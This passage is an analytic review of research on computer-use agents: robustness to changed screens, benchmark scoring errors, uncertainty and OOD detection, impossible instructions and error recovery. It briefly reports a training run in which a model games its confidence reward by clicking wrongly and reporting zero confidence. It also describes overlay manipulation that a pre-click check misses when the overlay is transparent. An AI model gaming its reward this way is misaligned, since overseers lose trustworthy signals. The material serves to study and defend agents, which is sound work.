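| GPT-4o | 55.7 | 48.9 | 42.8 | 23% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 39.7 | 31.3 | 25.5 | 36% |
| Llama-3-70B | 36.9 | 19.3 | 16.8 | 54% |

The model that did best on the standard phone also lost the smallest share of its successes when the phone's configuration changed. This supports the view that general ability helps with such changes, but the evidence is only indirect for screenshot agents because these models read text. The changed phones also made some tasks longer. When GPT-4o could not find the Wikipedia icon on the home screen, it tapped Walmart instead of looking for Wikipedia elsewhere.

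Larger models do not always perform better. In the test of different users' phones, Qwen3-VL-30B completed 47.6% of the tasks, almost the same share as the 8-billion-parameter version, and there were fewer conditions in which it succeeded for every user. The larger model activates only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, so the comparison does not cleanly test whether a stronger model does better.

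More recent agents still perform worse on disturbed screens, as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did under everyday noise. These are the newest models in the paired tests described so far, and both came out before September 2026. We cannot tell from their losses how a later model such as GPT-6 Astra would perform on the same pairs of screens.

### Full completion and partial credit

Much of the argument that the newest models are progressing rapidly is based on scores for whole tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a harder successor to OSWorld, has 108 workflows, and people need about 1.6 hours to complete the median one. Agents take over 250 steps per task on average, compared with fewer than 30 in the original, and most tasks require information from at least two applications or services.

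The benchmark has a full-completion score, which counts a workflow only if the agent meets every requirement, and a partial-credit score, which also counts unfinished work. The original study in June 2026 reported a full-completion rate of 20.6%. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of GPT-6 Astra reported a partial-credit score of 72.6%.

The scores of 20.6% and 72.6% do not establish that agents improved over the three months, because the first counts only workflows completed in full and the second gives partial credit. Suppose each workflow had five equally weighted requirements, and an agent met each one independently with a probability of 72.6%. On average, it would earn 72.6% partial credit but complete only about 20% of the workflows in full (0.726 to the fifth power). The two published scores could therefore describe agents of nearly equal ability. Measuring progress would require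 the same kind of score for both agents.

A full-completion rate of 20.6% is still impressive for tasks this long. If every workflow took 250 steps and any uncorrected mistake ruined it, the agent would make such a mistake on only about 0.6% of its steps. The true error rate may be higher, because real workflows vary in length and the agent probably completes the shorter ones more often. Even so, an agent that often misclicked without noticing could hardly finish a fifth of the workflows.

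This is good evidence that strong agents can operate the screens in the benchmark, but weaker evidence that they can handle a changed version of them. Researchers could test the latter by running the same workflows on a second version of the 31 websites that OSWorld 2.0 hosts itself.

### Mistakes in the scores

Some recorded failures are not the agent's fault. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 150 public runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures, including 57 from OSWorld. They judged 23 of these verdicts (15.3%) to be wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.4% to 22.0%.

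In 16 cases the agent had completed the task but the checking script marked it as failed. In one of these, the agent had correctly listed five book recommendations. The other seven tasks were broken. One required the agent to find a laptop's battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery information.

Errors at this rate would affect about 9 of every 100 tasks for an agent with a recorded success rate of 40%. The agent's true success rate may not be 49%, because broken tasks should be excluded and Dong and colleagues did not check whether any recorded successes were wrong.

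Checkers can make that mistake too. *Veritas* (2026) audited the checking scripts for 82 tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional computer work. For 27 of them, the auditors found a wrong solution that the script accepted or a correct one that it rejected. They constructed these solutions to expose weaknesses, so the share of real runs judged wrongly may be much lower than 27 in 82.

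Such errors matter less in a paired test if they affect both versions equally. But a scoring script that looks for an element by its old name could mark every correct run on a redesigned page as a failure by the agent.

### How many failures begin with the screen

Dong and colleagues removed the wrong and unclear verdicts, which left 122 genuine failures. They attributed each one to the earliest mistake that made the run fail.

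| Main cause | Failures | Share | Largest subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking and feedback | 48 | 39.3% | Repeating an action that has no effect (36) |
| Planning | 43 | 35.2% | Repeating a plan that does not work (20) |
| Execution and grounding | 17 | 13.9% | Choosing the wrong control or position (9) |
| Other or ambiguous | 14 | 11.5% | Ambiguous between causes (8) |

Planning and checking errors account for about three quarters of the 122 failures, and grounding errors for only 9 (7%). In one run, an agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times even though the page kept showing "No Results", which more accurate coordinates would not have prevented.

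The 7% may understate how often poor grounding contributes to failure. When an agent repeats a click that had no effect, the run may count as a checking failure even if the first click missed its target. If all 36 runs of this kind began with a missed click, poor grounding would have contributed to 45 failures, or 37%. The true figure is probably between 7% and 37%.

A failure's label can hide its original cause. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which covers language-model agents in general, traced 44 runs labeled "incorrect verification" back to their origins. Wrong decisions accounted for 16 runs, fabricated information for another 16, and misread observations for 4. Perception errors therefore caused some of the apparent checking failures, but not most of them.

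Deciding what caused a failure is also partly a matter of judgement. Two AI models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet, labelled all the runs in the audit, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including every run on which the models disagreed. The models agreed only moderately on the causes of failure, with a kappa of 0.41 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The broad ranking of causes is more reliable than the exact percentages.

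Other studies also find that most failures are not perception errors, but their categories have similar problems. *EgoUseBench* (2026) tests agents while their first-person context changes. Its published counts for five models in the computer-use setting list 281 failures, none of them perception errors. However, all 199 of UI-TARS's failures are classed as "state control", so the category explains little about why they happened.

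*Anchor* (2026) examined 3,395 failed attempts by agents to use business software through screenshots. The agents broke rules about timing in 90.5% of these attempts and rules about sourcing materials in 85.8%. Agents working through a browser made similar mistakes, which suggests that understanding the business process was a major obstacle. But screenshots also made detailed form editing harder, and typing a date into the wrong field can break a timing rule even if the agent understands it.

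None of these studies deliberately changed the screens, so their percentages describe failures on standard tests. An agent that makes few grounding errors on those tests might make many more after a redesign. The mix of causes will also change as models improve. If a stronger model eliminated half of the planning and checking failures in Dong and colleagues' sample but none of the others, execution and grounding errors would rise from 13.9% to about 22% of the remaining failures, even though their number had not changed.

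## Detecting unfamiliar screens and unreliable clicks

More varied training and stronger models leave many failures in place, so it would help to recognise a doubtful step before the agent clicks. Developers can check for three different problems:

- The input is unlike the training data (OOD detection).
- The click is likely to be wrong (error prediction).
- No correct click exists on this screen (infeasibility).

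A step can have one of these problems without the others.

| Situation | Unfamiliar input? | Click likely to be wrong? | Impossible instruction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new accounting program with one large Submit button | Yes | No | No |
| A 10-pixel icon in the crowded toolbar of a common program | No | Yes | No |
| "Click Submit" on an ordinary form that has no Submit button | No | Yes | Yes |
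| "Set a reminder" after an update swaps what the star and flag do | No | Yes | No |

After an update like the one with the star and flag, neither the screenshot nor the model's clicks contain any sign of the problem.

### How GEM measures unfamiliarity

Wu and colleagues designed GEM to detect OOD inputs for GUI agents. It uses embeddings, which are vectors that a network computes as internal summaries of its input. GEM needs no examples of unfamiliar screens, only the agent's training data:

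1. Run the agent on its k training examples and record an embedding e_i for each pair of screenshot and instruction.
2. Average the embeddings to find their centre, the centroid μ.
3. Calculate each example's distance from the centroid, d_i = ‖e_i − μ‖.
4. Fit a Gaussian mixture, which is a sum of several bell curves, to these distances.
5. Accept a new input if its distance lies within three standard deviations of the centre of any curve. Otherwise, flag it.

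A single curve would fit badly because the distances form clusters, even when all the examples come from one dataset. The fitting algorithm alternates between estimating which curve each distance belongs to and adjusting the curves to match. To choose the number of curves, m, GEM minimises

BIC(m) = −2 log L + m log k,

where L is the likelihood of the distances under the fitted mixture. The second term penalises extra curves.

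Suppose two curves are centred at distances of 10 and 20 from the centroid, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 1. GEM then accepts distances from 8.5 to 11.5 and from 17 to 23. It flags an input at 14, although many training examples lie farther away. However, GEM ignores the direction in which an embedding lies, so it accepts any input at 20, even an unfamiliar screen.

### Near-perfect scores and missed desktop screens

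To test GEM, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B on AITZ, a dataset of phone screens and actions from more than 70 Android apps. They used AITZ's test examples as familiar inputs and examples from eight other datasets as unfamiliar ones.

Five existing detection methods did poorly. The best also measured distance from a centroid, but with a single cut-off. When set to accept 95% of familiar inputs, it accepted 32% of unfamiliar inputs from websites, 46% of those from computers and 49% of those from phones. The other four accepted between 69% and 98%.

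GEM's accuracy was 100% on five of the eight datasets and at least 89.5% on the rest. The table also shows the share of unfamiliar inputs that GEM wrongly accepted. These shares are calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall, which are consistent only if familiar inputs are the positive class.

| Unfamiliar dataset | Accuracy (%) | Unfamiliar inputs accepted (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
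| AndroidControl | 99.4 | 1% |
| OS-Kairos, Meta-GUI and ScreenSpot (phones) | 100 each | 0% |
| OmniACT (desktop) | 89.5 | 44% |
| ScreenSpot (desktop) | 96.9 | 48% |
| OmniACT and ScreenSpot (web) | 100 each | 0% |

GEM was 96.9% accurate in the test on ScreenSpot's desktop screens, even though it failed to flag almost half of those screens as unfamiliar. The test had about 14 familiar inputs for every unfamiliar one, so a detector that accepted every input as familiar would have scored about 93%. On computers, GEM's main advantage over the best older method was that it raised no false alarms on familiar inputs.

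The perfect scores may also show only that GEM can tell datasets apart. Each collection has its own screen formats and ways of wording instructions, and some include Chinese apps or iPhones. AndroidControl covers 833 Android apps, probably including some that also appear in AITZ, yet GEM flagged about 99% of its inputs. GEM accepted nearly half of the desktop screens, which look much less like Android phones. Its distances therefore don't closely match what a person would call unfamiliar.

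GEM's results also depended on the model that supplied the embeddings. With OS-Atlas, a model built for interfaces, accuracy on the phone datasets fell to 33%. Wu and colleagues attribute this to OS-Atlas's earlier training on most of these datasets, which would make it reasonable to accept their inputs. But this doesn't explain the 83% accuracy on websites, which is almost exactly what accepting every input would give.

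None of these experiments tested a rearranged page in a known app. If an update swaps Submit and Cancel, the instruction and most of the screenshot stay the same, so the embedding may hardly change. GEM's accepted bands must also cover screens from more than 70 apps. GEM would probably accept the changed page, but only a test with paired screens could confirm this. Training on some AITZ apps and testing on the others would also help, because the familiar and unfamiliar inputs would then come from the same collection.

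Wu and colleagues used computer and web tasks to represent requests for functions that don't exist, so the results don't show whether GEM would flag an impossible request on a familiar phone screen.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong actions

Distance from the training data is also a poor guide to whether the agent will succeed. Within AITZ, the agent tended to choose correct actions more often for examples farther from the centroid, though accuracy dipped at middle distances. Wu and colleagues suggest that distant examples are easier to learn because they are less easily confused with others.

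Using GEM to decide when the agent should hand a step to GPT-4o raised the share of correct actions from 49.4% to 58.8% on a mixture of AITZ and OS-Kairos. GEM itself added 0.05 seconds to the 0.77 seconds that each input took.

Since GEM separates these two datasets perfectly, it presumably sent every OS-Kairos step to GPT-4o and left every AITZ step to the fine-tuned agent. The gain shows that GPT-4o did better than the fine-tuned agent on OS-Kairos. To judge the detector's value, we would also need GPT-4o's score on the whole mixture and the score when the same number of steps, chosen at random, are sent to GPT-4o.

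### How many alarms would be right

A detector's usefulness also depends on how common unfamiliar screens are. Suppose an agent meets 1,000 screens, 50 of them OOD, and its detector accepts 95% of familiar screens and 32% of OOD screens, rates that match the best result for the older methods.

| | Familiar | OOD | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screens | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Accepted | 902.5 | 16 | 918.5 |
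| Flagged | 47.5 | 34 | 81.5 |

The detector raises about 82 alarms, and 34 of them (42%) are correct. If only 5 of the 1,000 screens were OOD, it would raise about 53 alarms, of which 3 or 4 would be correct. A user would soon learn to ignore the alarms, even though the detector's detection and false-alarm rates would be unchanged.

An alarm that correctly flags an OOD screen may still interrupt a correct click. Suppose the agent clicks correctly on 90% of familiar screens and 70% of OOD ones, and that within each group the alarms are unrelated to the errors. The agent then makes 110 wrong clicks. The 82 alarms stop about 15 of these and 67 correct clicks. To prevent more wrong clicks, the software needs a signal that better predicts which clicks are wrong.

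### Predicting errors from scattered clicks

In *SafeGround*, Wang, Fan and Wang (2026) look for such a signal by repeatedly asking the model the same question about an unchanged screenshot. If the model is unsure where a button is, its answers should point to different places. *MVP* found similar disagreement between answers when the model was shown slightly different views of the same screen.

The model samples ten clicks. The software divides the screen into squares 14 pixels wide and counts the clicks in each. It keeps only squares with more than 30% as many clicks as the fullest one, then joins neighbouring squares into regions. Each of the M regions gets a score S, the average share of the clicks per square, and p_i is region i's share of the total score. SafeGround then calculates three measures of uncertainty:

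- ambiguity, 1 − (S_1 − S_2) / S_1, which is high when the two best regions have similar scores;
- dispersion, −(sum of p_i log p_i) / log M, which is high when the regions have similar shares;
- lack of concentration, 1 − (sum of p_i²), which is high when no region dominates.

The combined score gives ambiguity and dispersion a weight of 0.2 each and lack of concentration a weight of 0.6. If six clicks fall in one square and four in a distant one, ambiguity is 0.67, dispersion is 0.97 and lack of concentration is 0.48, so the combined score is 0.62. Ten clicks in ten separate squares score 0.94, while ten in the same square score 0.02.

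When ten sampled clicks split eight to two, the uncertainty score is only 0.04, because the 30% rule removes the smaller group. But SafeGround picks its final answer at random from all ten clicks, so one time in five it would execute a click from the smaller group despite the low score. Clicking inside the largest group, as MVP does, would avoid this.

Wang and colleagues tested the score on ScreenSpot-Pro with six models. For each model, they calculated the probability that a randomly chosen wrong click has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one. A random score would give 0.5, and the results ranged from 0.63 for GTA1-7B to 0.82 for a version of GUI-Actor. The score beat one based on output-token probabilities on all four models that allowed a comparison, although sometimes only by about 0.02. They note that the scatter of clicks is less informative for models whose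 samples hardly vary.

### A limit on the error rate

SafeGround uses the uncertainty score to decide whether to accept or reject a click. This is selective prediction, in which a system acts only when its confidence passes a threshold. The user sets the largest acceptable error rate, α, and the software then uses labelled calibration examples to look for a suitable threshold.

For each possible threshold, SafeGround counts the accepted clicks, n, and the wrong clicks among them, X. The observed error rate X / n could be low by luck, so SafeGround calculates an upper bound: the highest true error rate at which X or fewer errors would occur at least 5% of the time. If 25 of 100 accepted clicks are wrong, the bound is about 33%, which is within a limit of α = 34%. SafeGround chooses the most permissive threshold whose bound is no higher than α.

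Wang and colleagues conclude that the error rate among accepted clicks has at least a 95% probability of staying within the limit, but their proof covers only a single threshold fixed in advance. SafeGround tries as many thresholds as there are calibration examples and keeps the largest that passes, which makes it more likely that one passes by chance. The true probability could therefore be below 95%. Over 100 random splits of ScreenSpot-Pro, the average error rate stayed below the limit for every model.

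Even the strictest error limit in the main results allows up to 34% of accepted clicks to be wrong. GTA1-7B could not meet any of the listed limits below 46%, because too many of its wrong clicks looked as certain as its correct ones. SafeGround does report when a limit cannot be met, so a developer finds out before releasing the agent.

### When calibration and use differ

The guarantee also requires the calibration cases and the later cases to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change the probability of any outcome. Wang and colleagues mention this requirement only in the appendix. Random splits of one benchmark satisfy it by design, so the experiment checks the method without testing it under distribution shift.

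Suppose a developer calibrates SafeGround at normal zoom, and 25 of 100 accepted clicks are wrong. A user then sets the browser zoom to 70%. The model clicks as precisely as before, but 10 of the 75 correct clicks now land just outside the smaller buttons. The ten samples for each click are still close together, so the uncertainty scores don't change and SafeGround accepts the same 100 clicks. The error rate rises to 35%, above the 34% limit.

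Scattered clicks across repeated attempts reveal an unstable answer, but a model that relies on memorised positions could make a larger error without any scatter. If a button has moved and the model clicks its old position ten times out of ten, the uncertainty score is close to zero, just as it would be if every click were correct.

Even without any shift, the limit also holds only on average over the calibration cases. An agent with a 30% error rate overall might get 10% of its accepted clicks wrong in one program and 60% in another. A company that uses only the second program would need calibration examples from that program.

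Recalibrating on new labelled examples can restore the guarantee after an update, but someone has to know that the update matters. An OOD detector might help decide when to recalibrate if it can recognise updates within a familiar program, but Wu and colleagues did not test this.

### Handing uncertain clicks to Gemini

SafeGround can also pass uncertain clicks to a stronger model, a setup Wang and colleagues call a cascade. On ScreenSpot-Pro, Holo1.5-7B scored 52.4% alone and Gemini 3 Pro scored 53.3%. With the limit at 34% and Gemini answering the uncertain cases, together they scored 58.7%. The combination can beat both models because they fail on different questions and the uncertainty score helps choose between them. A cascade with Gemini raised GUI-Actor on Qwen2-VL from 40.8% to 55.2%, only about 2 points above Gemini alone.

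The 34% limit applies only to the clicks that SafeGround accepts. About 41% of the combined system's answers were wrong, so if the limit held, Gemini must have missed more than 41% of the cases it received, which were probably harder than average.

The prompt may also have understated Gemini's ability, because it required pixel coordinates and ruled out the 0-to-1000 scale. If Gemini locates targets better on that scale, it might match the cascade on its own. A fair comparison would let each model use the coordinate system it handles best.

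### Training a model to state its confidence

Asking the model once how confident it is would be faster than sampling ten clicks, but Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Trustworthy GUI Grounding via Self-Critiqued Reinforcement Learning*, found that existing models greatly overstate their confidence on ScreenSpot-Pro. They trained a model called HyperClick to write its confidence as a number from 0 to 1 after each click.

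Expected calibration error measures calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. Clicks are grouped by the model's stated confidence, and the error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by the number of clicks in each. If a model claims 90% confidence for 100 clicks and gets 30 right, that group has a gap of 0.60.

| Model | Expected calibration error |
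|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.631 |
| UI-TARS-7B | 0.589 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 0.481 |
| HyperClick-7B | 0.249 |

HyperClick's average gap was still 25 percentage points. The comparison also somewhat favours HyperClick, because it was trained to state its confidence in this format. The UI-TARS models followed instructions to do this poorly, so Zhang and colleagues had to ask for their confidence in a second question.

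HyperClick's training gives one reward for hitting the target, one for the right answer format, and one for accurate confidence:

confidence reward = 1 − (c − C)²

Here c is the stated confidence. The target value C is 1 for a click at the centre of the element, falls along a bell curve towards the edges, and is 0 outside the element's bounding box. The bell curve's standard deviation is a quarter of the box's width or height, so C is only about 0.14 at the middle of an edge. Training therefore teaches the model to report low confidence in clicks at the edge, even though they succeed.

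Zhang and colleagues intend C to rank clicks by quality, and they acknowledge that it is not the probability of success. This choice may limit how well HyperClick's confidence scores match its accuracy, but it helped the model click more accurately. On ScreenSpot-v2, accuracy was 93.7% with the bell curve, 92.7% with a 1 or 0 in its place, and 92.3% without the confidence reward.

Another test trained the model with the confidence reward alone. The model learned to click in the wrong place and output a confidence of 0, which earned the full reward even though its accuracy was 2.1%. Training therefore needs a separate reward for correct clicks.

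HyperClick needs annotated targets for training but not for producing its confidence during use. Wang and colleagues, who developed SafeGround, are therefore wrong to object that the need for annotations rules it out there. The two methods have no shared measure of success. Wang and colleagues checked whether SafeGround ranks wrong clicks below correct ones, and Zhang and colleagues checked whether HyperClick's confidence matches its accuracy. A model that gave 90% confidence to every correct click and 89% to every wrong one would rank them perfectly but be badly calibrated.

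HyperClick's training data came from phone, web and desktop collections other than ScreenSpot-Pro, so its results on ScreenSpot-Pro involve some unfamiliar software. But without a calibration error for ordinary screens, we can't tell how much the change of software mattered. Zhang and colleagues did not test an agent that abstains when its confidence is low or extend the method to planning. A model may be rightly confident that it has found a link even though clicking it is the wrong next step.

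### Instructions with no correct click

Every instruction in ScreenSpot-Pro has a target, so the results for SafeGround and HyperClick don't show how they handle impossible requests. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *VenusBench-GD*, wrote 900 instructions that match no element on the screen. They started from valid instructions and changed the type, text, position or appearance of the element described. They prompted models to answer [-1, -1] if the task was infeasible. They found that most models built for interfaces were poor at refusing, and attribute this to overfitting.

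Huang, Ju and colleagues (2026) ran three models on these items in *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?*. UI-TARS-1.5 succeeded on 26.8%, Qwen3-VL-8B on 19.2% and the larger Qwen3-VL-32B on 12.8%, so a stronger model is not necessarily more likely to refuse.

The ConflictGUI benchmark pairs possible and impossible instructions on the same screenshots, which come from three existing collections of phone tasks. Some impossible instructions contradict themselves, such as one to click the delete button to save a file. Others conflict with the screen, such as one to click the red button when every button is blue. Because both instructions in a pair use the same screenshot, its familiarity cannot explain a difference in results between them.

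The table shows success rates in percent. For an impossible instruction, the agent succeeds only if it stops and reports the conflict. In the last column, the prompt also tells the agent to check whether the instruction is feasible.

| Model | Possible instructions | Conflicts with the screen | Conflicts, with the added prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.2 | 1.1 | 48.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.7 | 11.5 | 42.2 |
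| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74.2 | 13.2 | 42.2 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 77.6 | 5.0 | 23.6 |
| AgentCPM-GUI | 84.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

In 74% of the cases where the instruction conflicted with the screen, GPT-5 carried out the same type of action that the original, possible instruction required, so the strict scoring doesn't explain the low scores. The added prompt helped GPT-5 greatly without lowering its score on possible instructions, which means many of its failures came from not checking. The prompt had little effect on AgentCPM-GUI, which had the highest score on possible instructions. Huang and colleagues suggest that training on interfaces may strengthen the tendency to act.

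Some agents mentioned the conflict in their reasoning and clicked anyway. To prevent this, Huang and colleagues developed ConflictGuard, which combines the prompt with a change to the model's internal activations. They first find the direction in which these activations differ between possible and impossible instructions. During use, if the activations point far enough in that direction, ConflictGuard adds a vector that makes stopping more likely.

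Across five models, this raised the average success rate on impossible instructions from 6.9% to 58.6% and lowered it on possible ones from 75.8% to 73.2%. Without the threshold, when the software added the vector to every input, UI-TARS-1.5's success rate on possible instructions fell from 76.8% to 29.2%.

Huang and colleagues ran a limited test of ConflictGuard under distribution shift, calibrating it on one collection and testing it on another. Its success rates on impossible instructions were about 4 to 6 points lower than with the full calibration data. ConflictGuard requires access to the model's activations, so developers cannot apply it to models available only through an online service, such as GPT-5.

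ConflictGuard's benefit also depends on how many instructions are impossible. Nearly half of ConflictGUI's test instructions are, but if only 20 of 1,000 real instructions were, ConflictGuard with Qwen3-VL-8B would handle about 12 more impossible instructions correctly and fail on about 34 possible ones that the model would otherwise have completed. With Qwen3-VL-32B, those numbers would be about 14 and 10. ConflictGuard could still be worthwhile with the smaller model if acting on an impossible instruction might delete a file, while a false refusal only means the user has to ask again. *MEGA-GUI* describes a similar trade-off on OSWorld-G, which has 54 impossible instructions and 510 possible ones.

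A single screenshot also may not show whether a request is impossible. The Submit button could be further down the page or behind a cookie notice, so the agent should scroll or close the notice before giving up. Huang and colleagues tested 50 longer tasks in which the conflict became clear only after several steps. Qwen3-VL-8B handled 2% of them correctly on its own, 12% with the added prompt and 36% with ConflictGuard.

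## Recovering during a task

Confidence thresholds and handover to a stronger model prevent some wrong clicks, but not all. After a wrong click, the agent has to continue from whatever screen the click produced, which can lead to more mistakes.

### How one mistake leads to another

Suppose an agent tries to click Submit but hits the Help link beside it, which opens a help page. The people who recorded the training demonstrations seldom clicked Help by accident, so few demonstrations show how to get back from a help page to the form. The agent's own click has taken it to an unfamiliar screen, even though the software hasn't changed, and its next click is more likely to be wrong.

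Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting harm can grow with the square of the task's length. Take a model that learned by imitating an expert. On the screens the expert would visit, it departs from the expert's action with probability ε. If each step costs between 0 and 1 (for example, 1 for a mistake), then over T steps

expected cost of the model ≤ expected cost of the expert + T²ε.

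The first mistake can happen at any of the T steps, with a probability of at most about ε at each. In the worst case, every later step also goes wrong, for a total of up to T mistakes. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most about T × ε × T, or T²ε.

With ε at 0.1%, the agent makes at most 0.1 extra mistakes over 10 steps and 2.5 over 50, so making the task five times as long raises the limit 25 times. With ε at 5%, the limit for 50 steps is 125 extra mistakes, which is no use because the agent can make at most 50.

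The bound describes a worst case, but some problems behave this way. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite one in which a model predicts each item in a sequence from the item before it, so a mistake carries forward. By their formula, an error rate of 5% leads to about 20 mistakes in 50 items, compared with 2.5 if each mistake affected only its own item.

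They also prove that the extra cost is at most uTε. The term ε is the error rate on the screens the model itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert could close the help page and carry on, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to the task's length. If the wrong click submitted an unfinished application, u could be as large as T. The extra cost therefore depends on both how often the model makes mistakes and how easily the expert can repair them.

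### A simple calculation and its limits

An agent that gets each step right with 95% probability completes a 50-step task without a mistake about 8% of the time (0.95 to the 50th power). If it repairs 60% of its mistakes, only 2% of its steps leave a lasting mistake, and it completes the task about 36% of the time (0.98 to the 50th power). Raising its accuracy per step to 98% without any repairs would have the same effect.

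This calculation assumes that the steps are independent, so it leaves out the help-page problem, in which one mistake makes the next more likely. It also ignores differences between tasks, which can make the average success rate higher than the calculation suggests. Suppose the agent got 99% of steps right in half of its tasks and 91% in the other half. Its average accuracy would still be 95%, but it would complete about 31% of all tasks, nearly all of them from the easier half.

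In practice, successes and failures cluster by task. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that UI-TARS-1.5-7B had an average success rate of 27.3% on OSWorld and completed 9.5% of the tasks in all four of its runs. If every task were equally hard and the runs were independent, it would have completed about 0.6% of the tasks in all four.

Repairs also use up steps, and the runs Wu and colleagues recorded for *RealGUINoise* allowed only ten. The agent may repair some kinds of mistake much more often than others, so a single repair rate of 60% can be misleading.

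### Starting an agent after a mistake

To measure recovery directly, Bu and colleagues built the benchmark GUI-RobustEval from about 1,500 failed OSWorld runs by 12 agents. Experts found the action that caused each failure and corrected any unrelated mistakes before it. The software replays a run through the wrong action and a set number of steps after it. The agent under test then takes over, with the earlier steps in its prompt as if they were its own.

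The table shows how often agents completed the task, depending on how many steps after the mistake they took over. For the last column, a judge model read the agent's first written thought and decided whether the agent had noticed the mistake.

| Agent | 0 steps (%) | 1 step (%) | 3 steps (%) | 5 steps (%) | Noticed the mistake (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 55.1 | 46.1 | 36.9 | 33.5 | 65.4 |
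| Jedi-7B, with GPT-5.1 as planner | 55.8 | 44.2 | 32.2 | 29.1 | 34.6 |
| OpenCUA-32B | 45.5 | 37.2 | 28.6 | 25.9 | 50.3 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 39.6 | 34.2 | 27.8 | 23.3 | 38.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4 | 16.5 | 13.1 | 11.2 | 33.9 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 28.7 | 15.6 | 8.1 | 10.4 | 5.9 |

Every agent did worse five steps after the mistake than one step after it. The first column is harder to interpret because the paper describes it both as the moment right after the wrong action and as a correct run with no mistake.

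Bu and colleagues suggest that the program's state moves further from the goal and that the record of wrong steps misleads the agent. An agent that takes over later also has more to undo and slightly fewer of its 50 steps left. The decline therefore fits the theory of compounding errors, but it is unclear how much of it comes from unfamiliar screens. Starting the agent on the same screens without the misleading history would at least isolate the history's effect.

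### Checking the screen just before the click

Some wrong clicks happen because the screen changes while the model is choosing an action. Xu (2026) measured how long Claude Opus 4.6 took to do this on ten OSWorld tasks in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*. The delay averaged 6.5 seconds and ranged from 3.2 to 13.2 seconds, long enough for a dialog to open where the button was.

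Xu's remedy takes a second screenshot immediately before the click and cancels the click in any of three cases:

- The square of 160 by 160 pixels around the target has changed (a similarity score below 0.92, where 1 means identical).
- More than 0.2% of the pixels elsewhere have changed noticeably.
- A new window has opened with a word such as "alert" or "warning" in its title.

The check adds less than 0.1 seconds and needs no further call to the model. It compares two images directly, so it still works if the model has misread the screen.

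Xu tested the check against deliberate manipulation, in which another program put something over the target during the delay. The check stopped the click in all 180 trials where the screen visibly changed, but in only one of the 45 where a transparent overlay left every pixel the same. An ordinary dialog changes the screen much as Xu's visible windows did, so the check should catch that too.

False alarms may be a bigger problem in ordinary use. Xu saw none in 30 trials without manipulation, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%. Even a rate of 2% per click would cause, on average, one needless stop in a typical 50-click task. Xu also calibrated the limits on a quiet desktop. On a 1920 by 1080 screen, 0.2% is about 4,150 pixels, whereas a 300 by 250 animated advertisement covers 75,000. It could block every click on the page unless the software ignored that area.

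*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar check for browsers. While the model is planning, the browser records any elements that appear, disappear, or change their text or size. If it has recorded a change by the time the agent is ready to act, the software cancels the action and alerts the user. The check adds less than 0.05 seconds per step but leaves a gap of about 0.13 seconds in which the page can change unnoticed.

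In the first test, ten agents ran without the check on nine custom-built pages and five real websites. In one case, an advertisement loads late and pushes a product out of place, so a click on the old position hits the advertisement. All seven agents that clicked on coordinates failed the cases where the layout changed. The three that selected page elements passed them, because an element keeps its identity when it moves.

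An agent that selects an element can still carry out a correct plan after a late change in layout, but two of those three agents, WebVoyager and Browser-Use, performed much worse under the visual disturbances in *RealGUINoise*.

Selecting an element does not protect the agent when the content changes but the position stays the same. In another case, the agent should buy a ticket only if it costs $600 or less, but the price rises from $500 to $700 while the agent is planning. All ten agents failed cases like this.

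One of the agents was tested with the check added, and it took no wrong actions in ten runs of each of the 14 cases. A warning in the prompt to watch for page updates made no difference. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless updates, such as a refreshed advertisement, can also stop the agent, but they don't report how often this happens.

Both studies count the wrong actions that a check prevents, not the tasks the agent goes on to finish. After a cancelled click, the agent still has to take a new screenshot and plan again. If a one-time password always expires before the agent can enter it, the check prevents a useless attempt but does not get the agent logged in.

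tianpan.co's *The GUI Agent That Clicked the Right Button on the Wrong Screen*, a blog post with no data of its own, also recommends waiting for animations to finish before taking the first screenshot. That might avoid some unnecessary stops, at the price of a short delay.

### Checking the result and going back

If the model clicks the wrong thing on a screen that hasn't changed, only a check after the click can reveal the mistake. Jiang and colleagues outline such a check but don't test it. After each action, the agent takes a screenshot and summarises the goal, the intended action and the observed effect. A language model then compares the effect with the intention, and if they don't match, the agent plans again from the new screen.

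One training example from Bu and colleagues shows a mistake that suits this method. An agent had to set an image's hue to 5.5 in GIMP. It typed the number without deleting the old one, so the field read "55155.9". The agent detected the obviously wrong value and selected the whole field to retype the number.

Judging each action takes extra time. Jiang and colleagues put one step of model reasoning at 5 to 15 seconds, so judging 50 actions would add about 4 to 13 minutes if each judgement took as long. The judgements can also be wrong. Bu and colleagues used a model to compare the screens before and after an action, and its judgements matched those of human experts on 90.6% of 200 steps.

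A judge that is right 90.6% of the time may not be accurate enough to trigger corrections. Suppose an agent gets 95% of 50 steps right, and the judge is wrong 9.4% of the time on both correct and incorrect steps. On average, the judge catches 2.3 of the 2.5 mistakes but also raises 4.5 false alarms, so about two thirds of its alarms would interrupt an agent that was doing the right thing.

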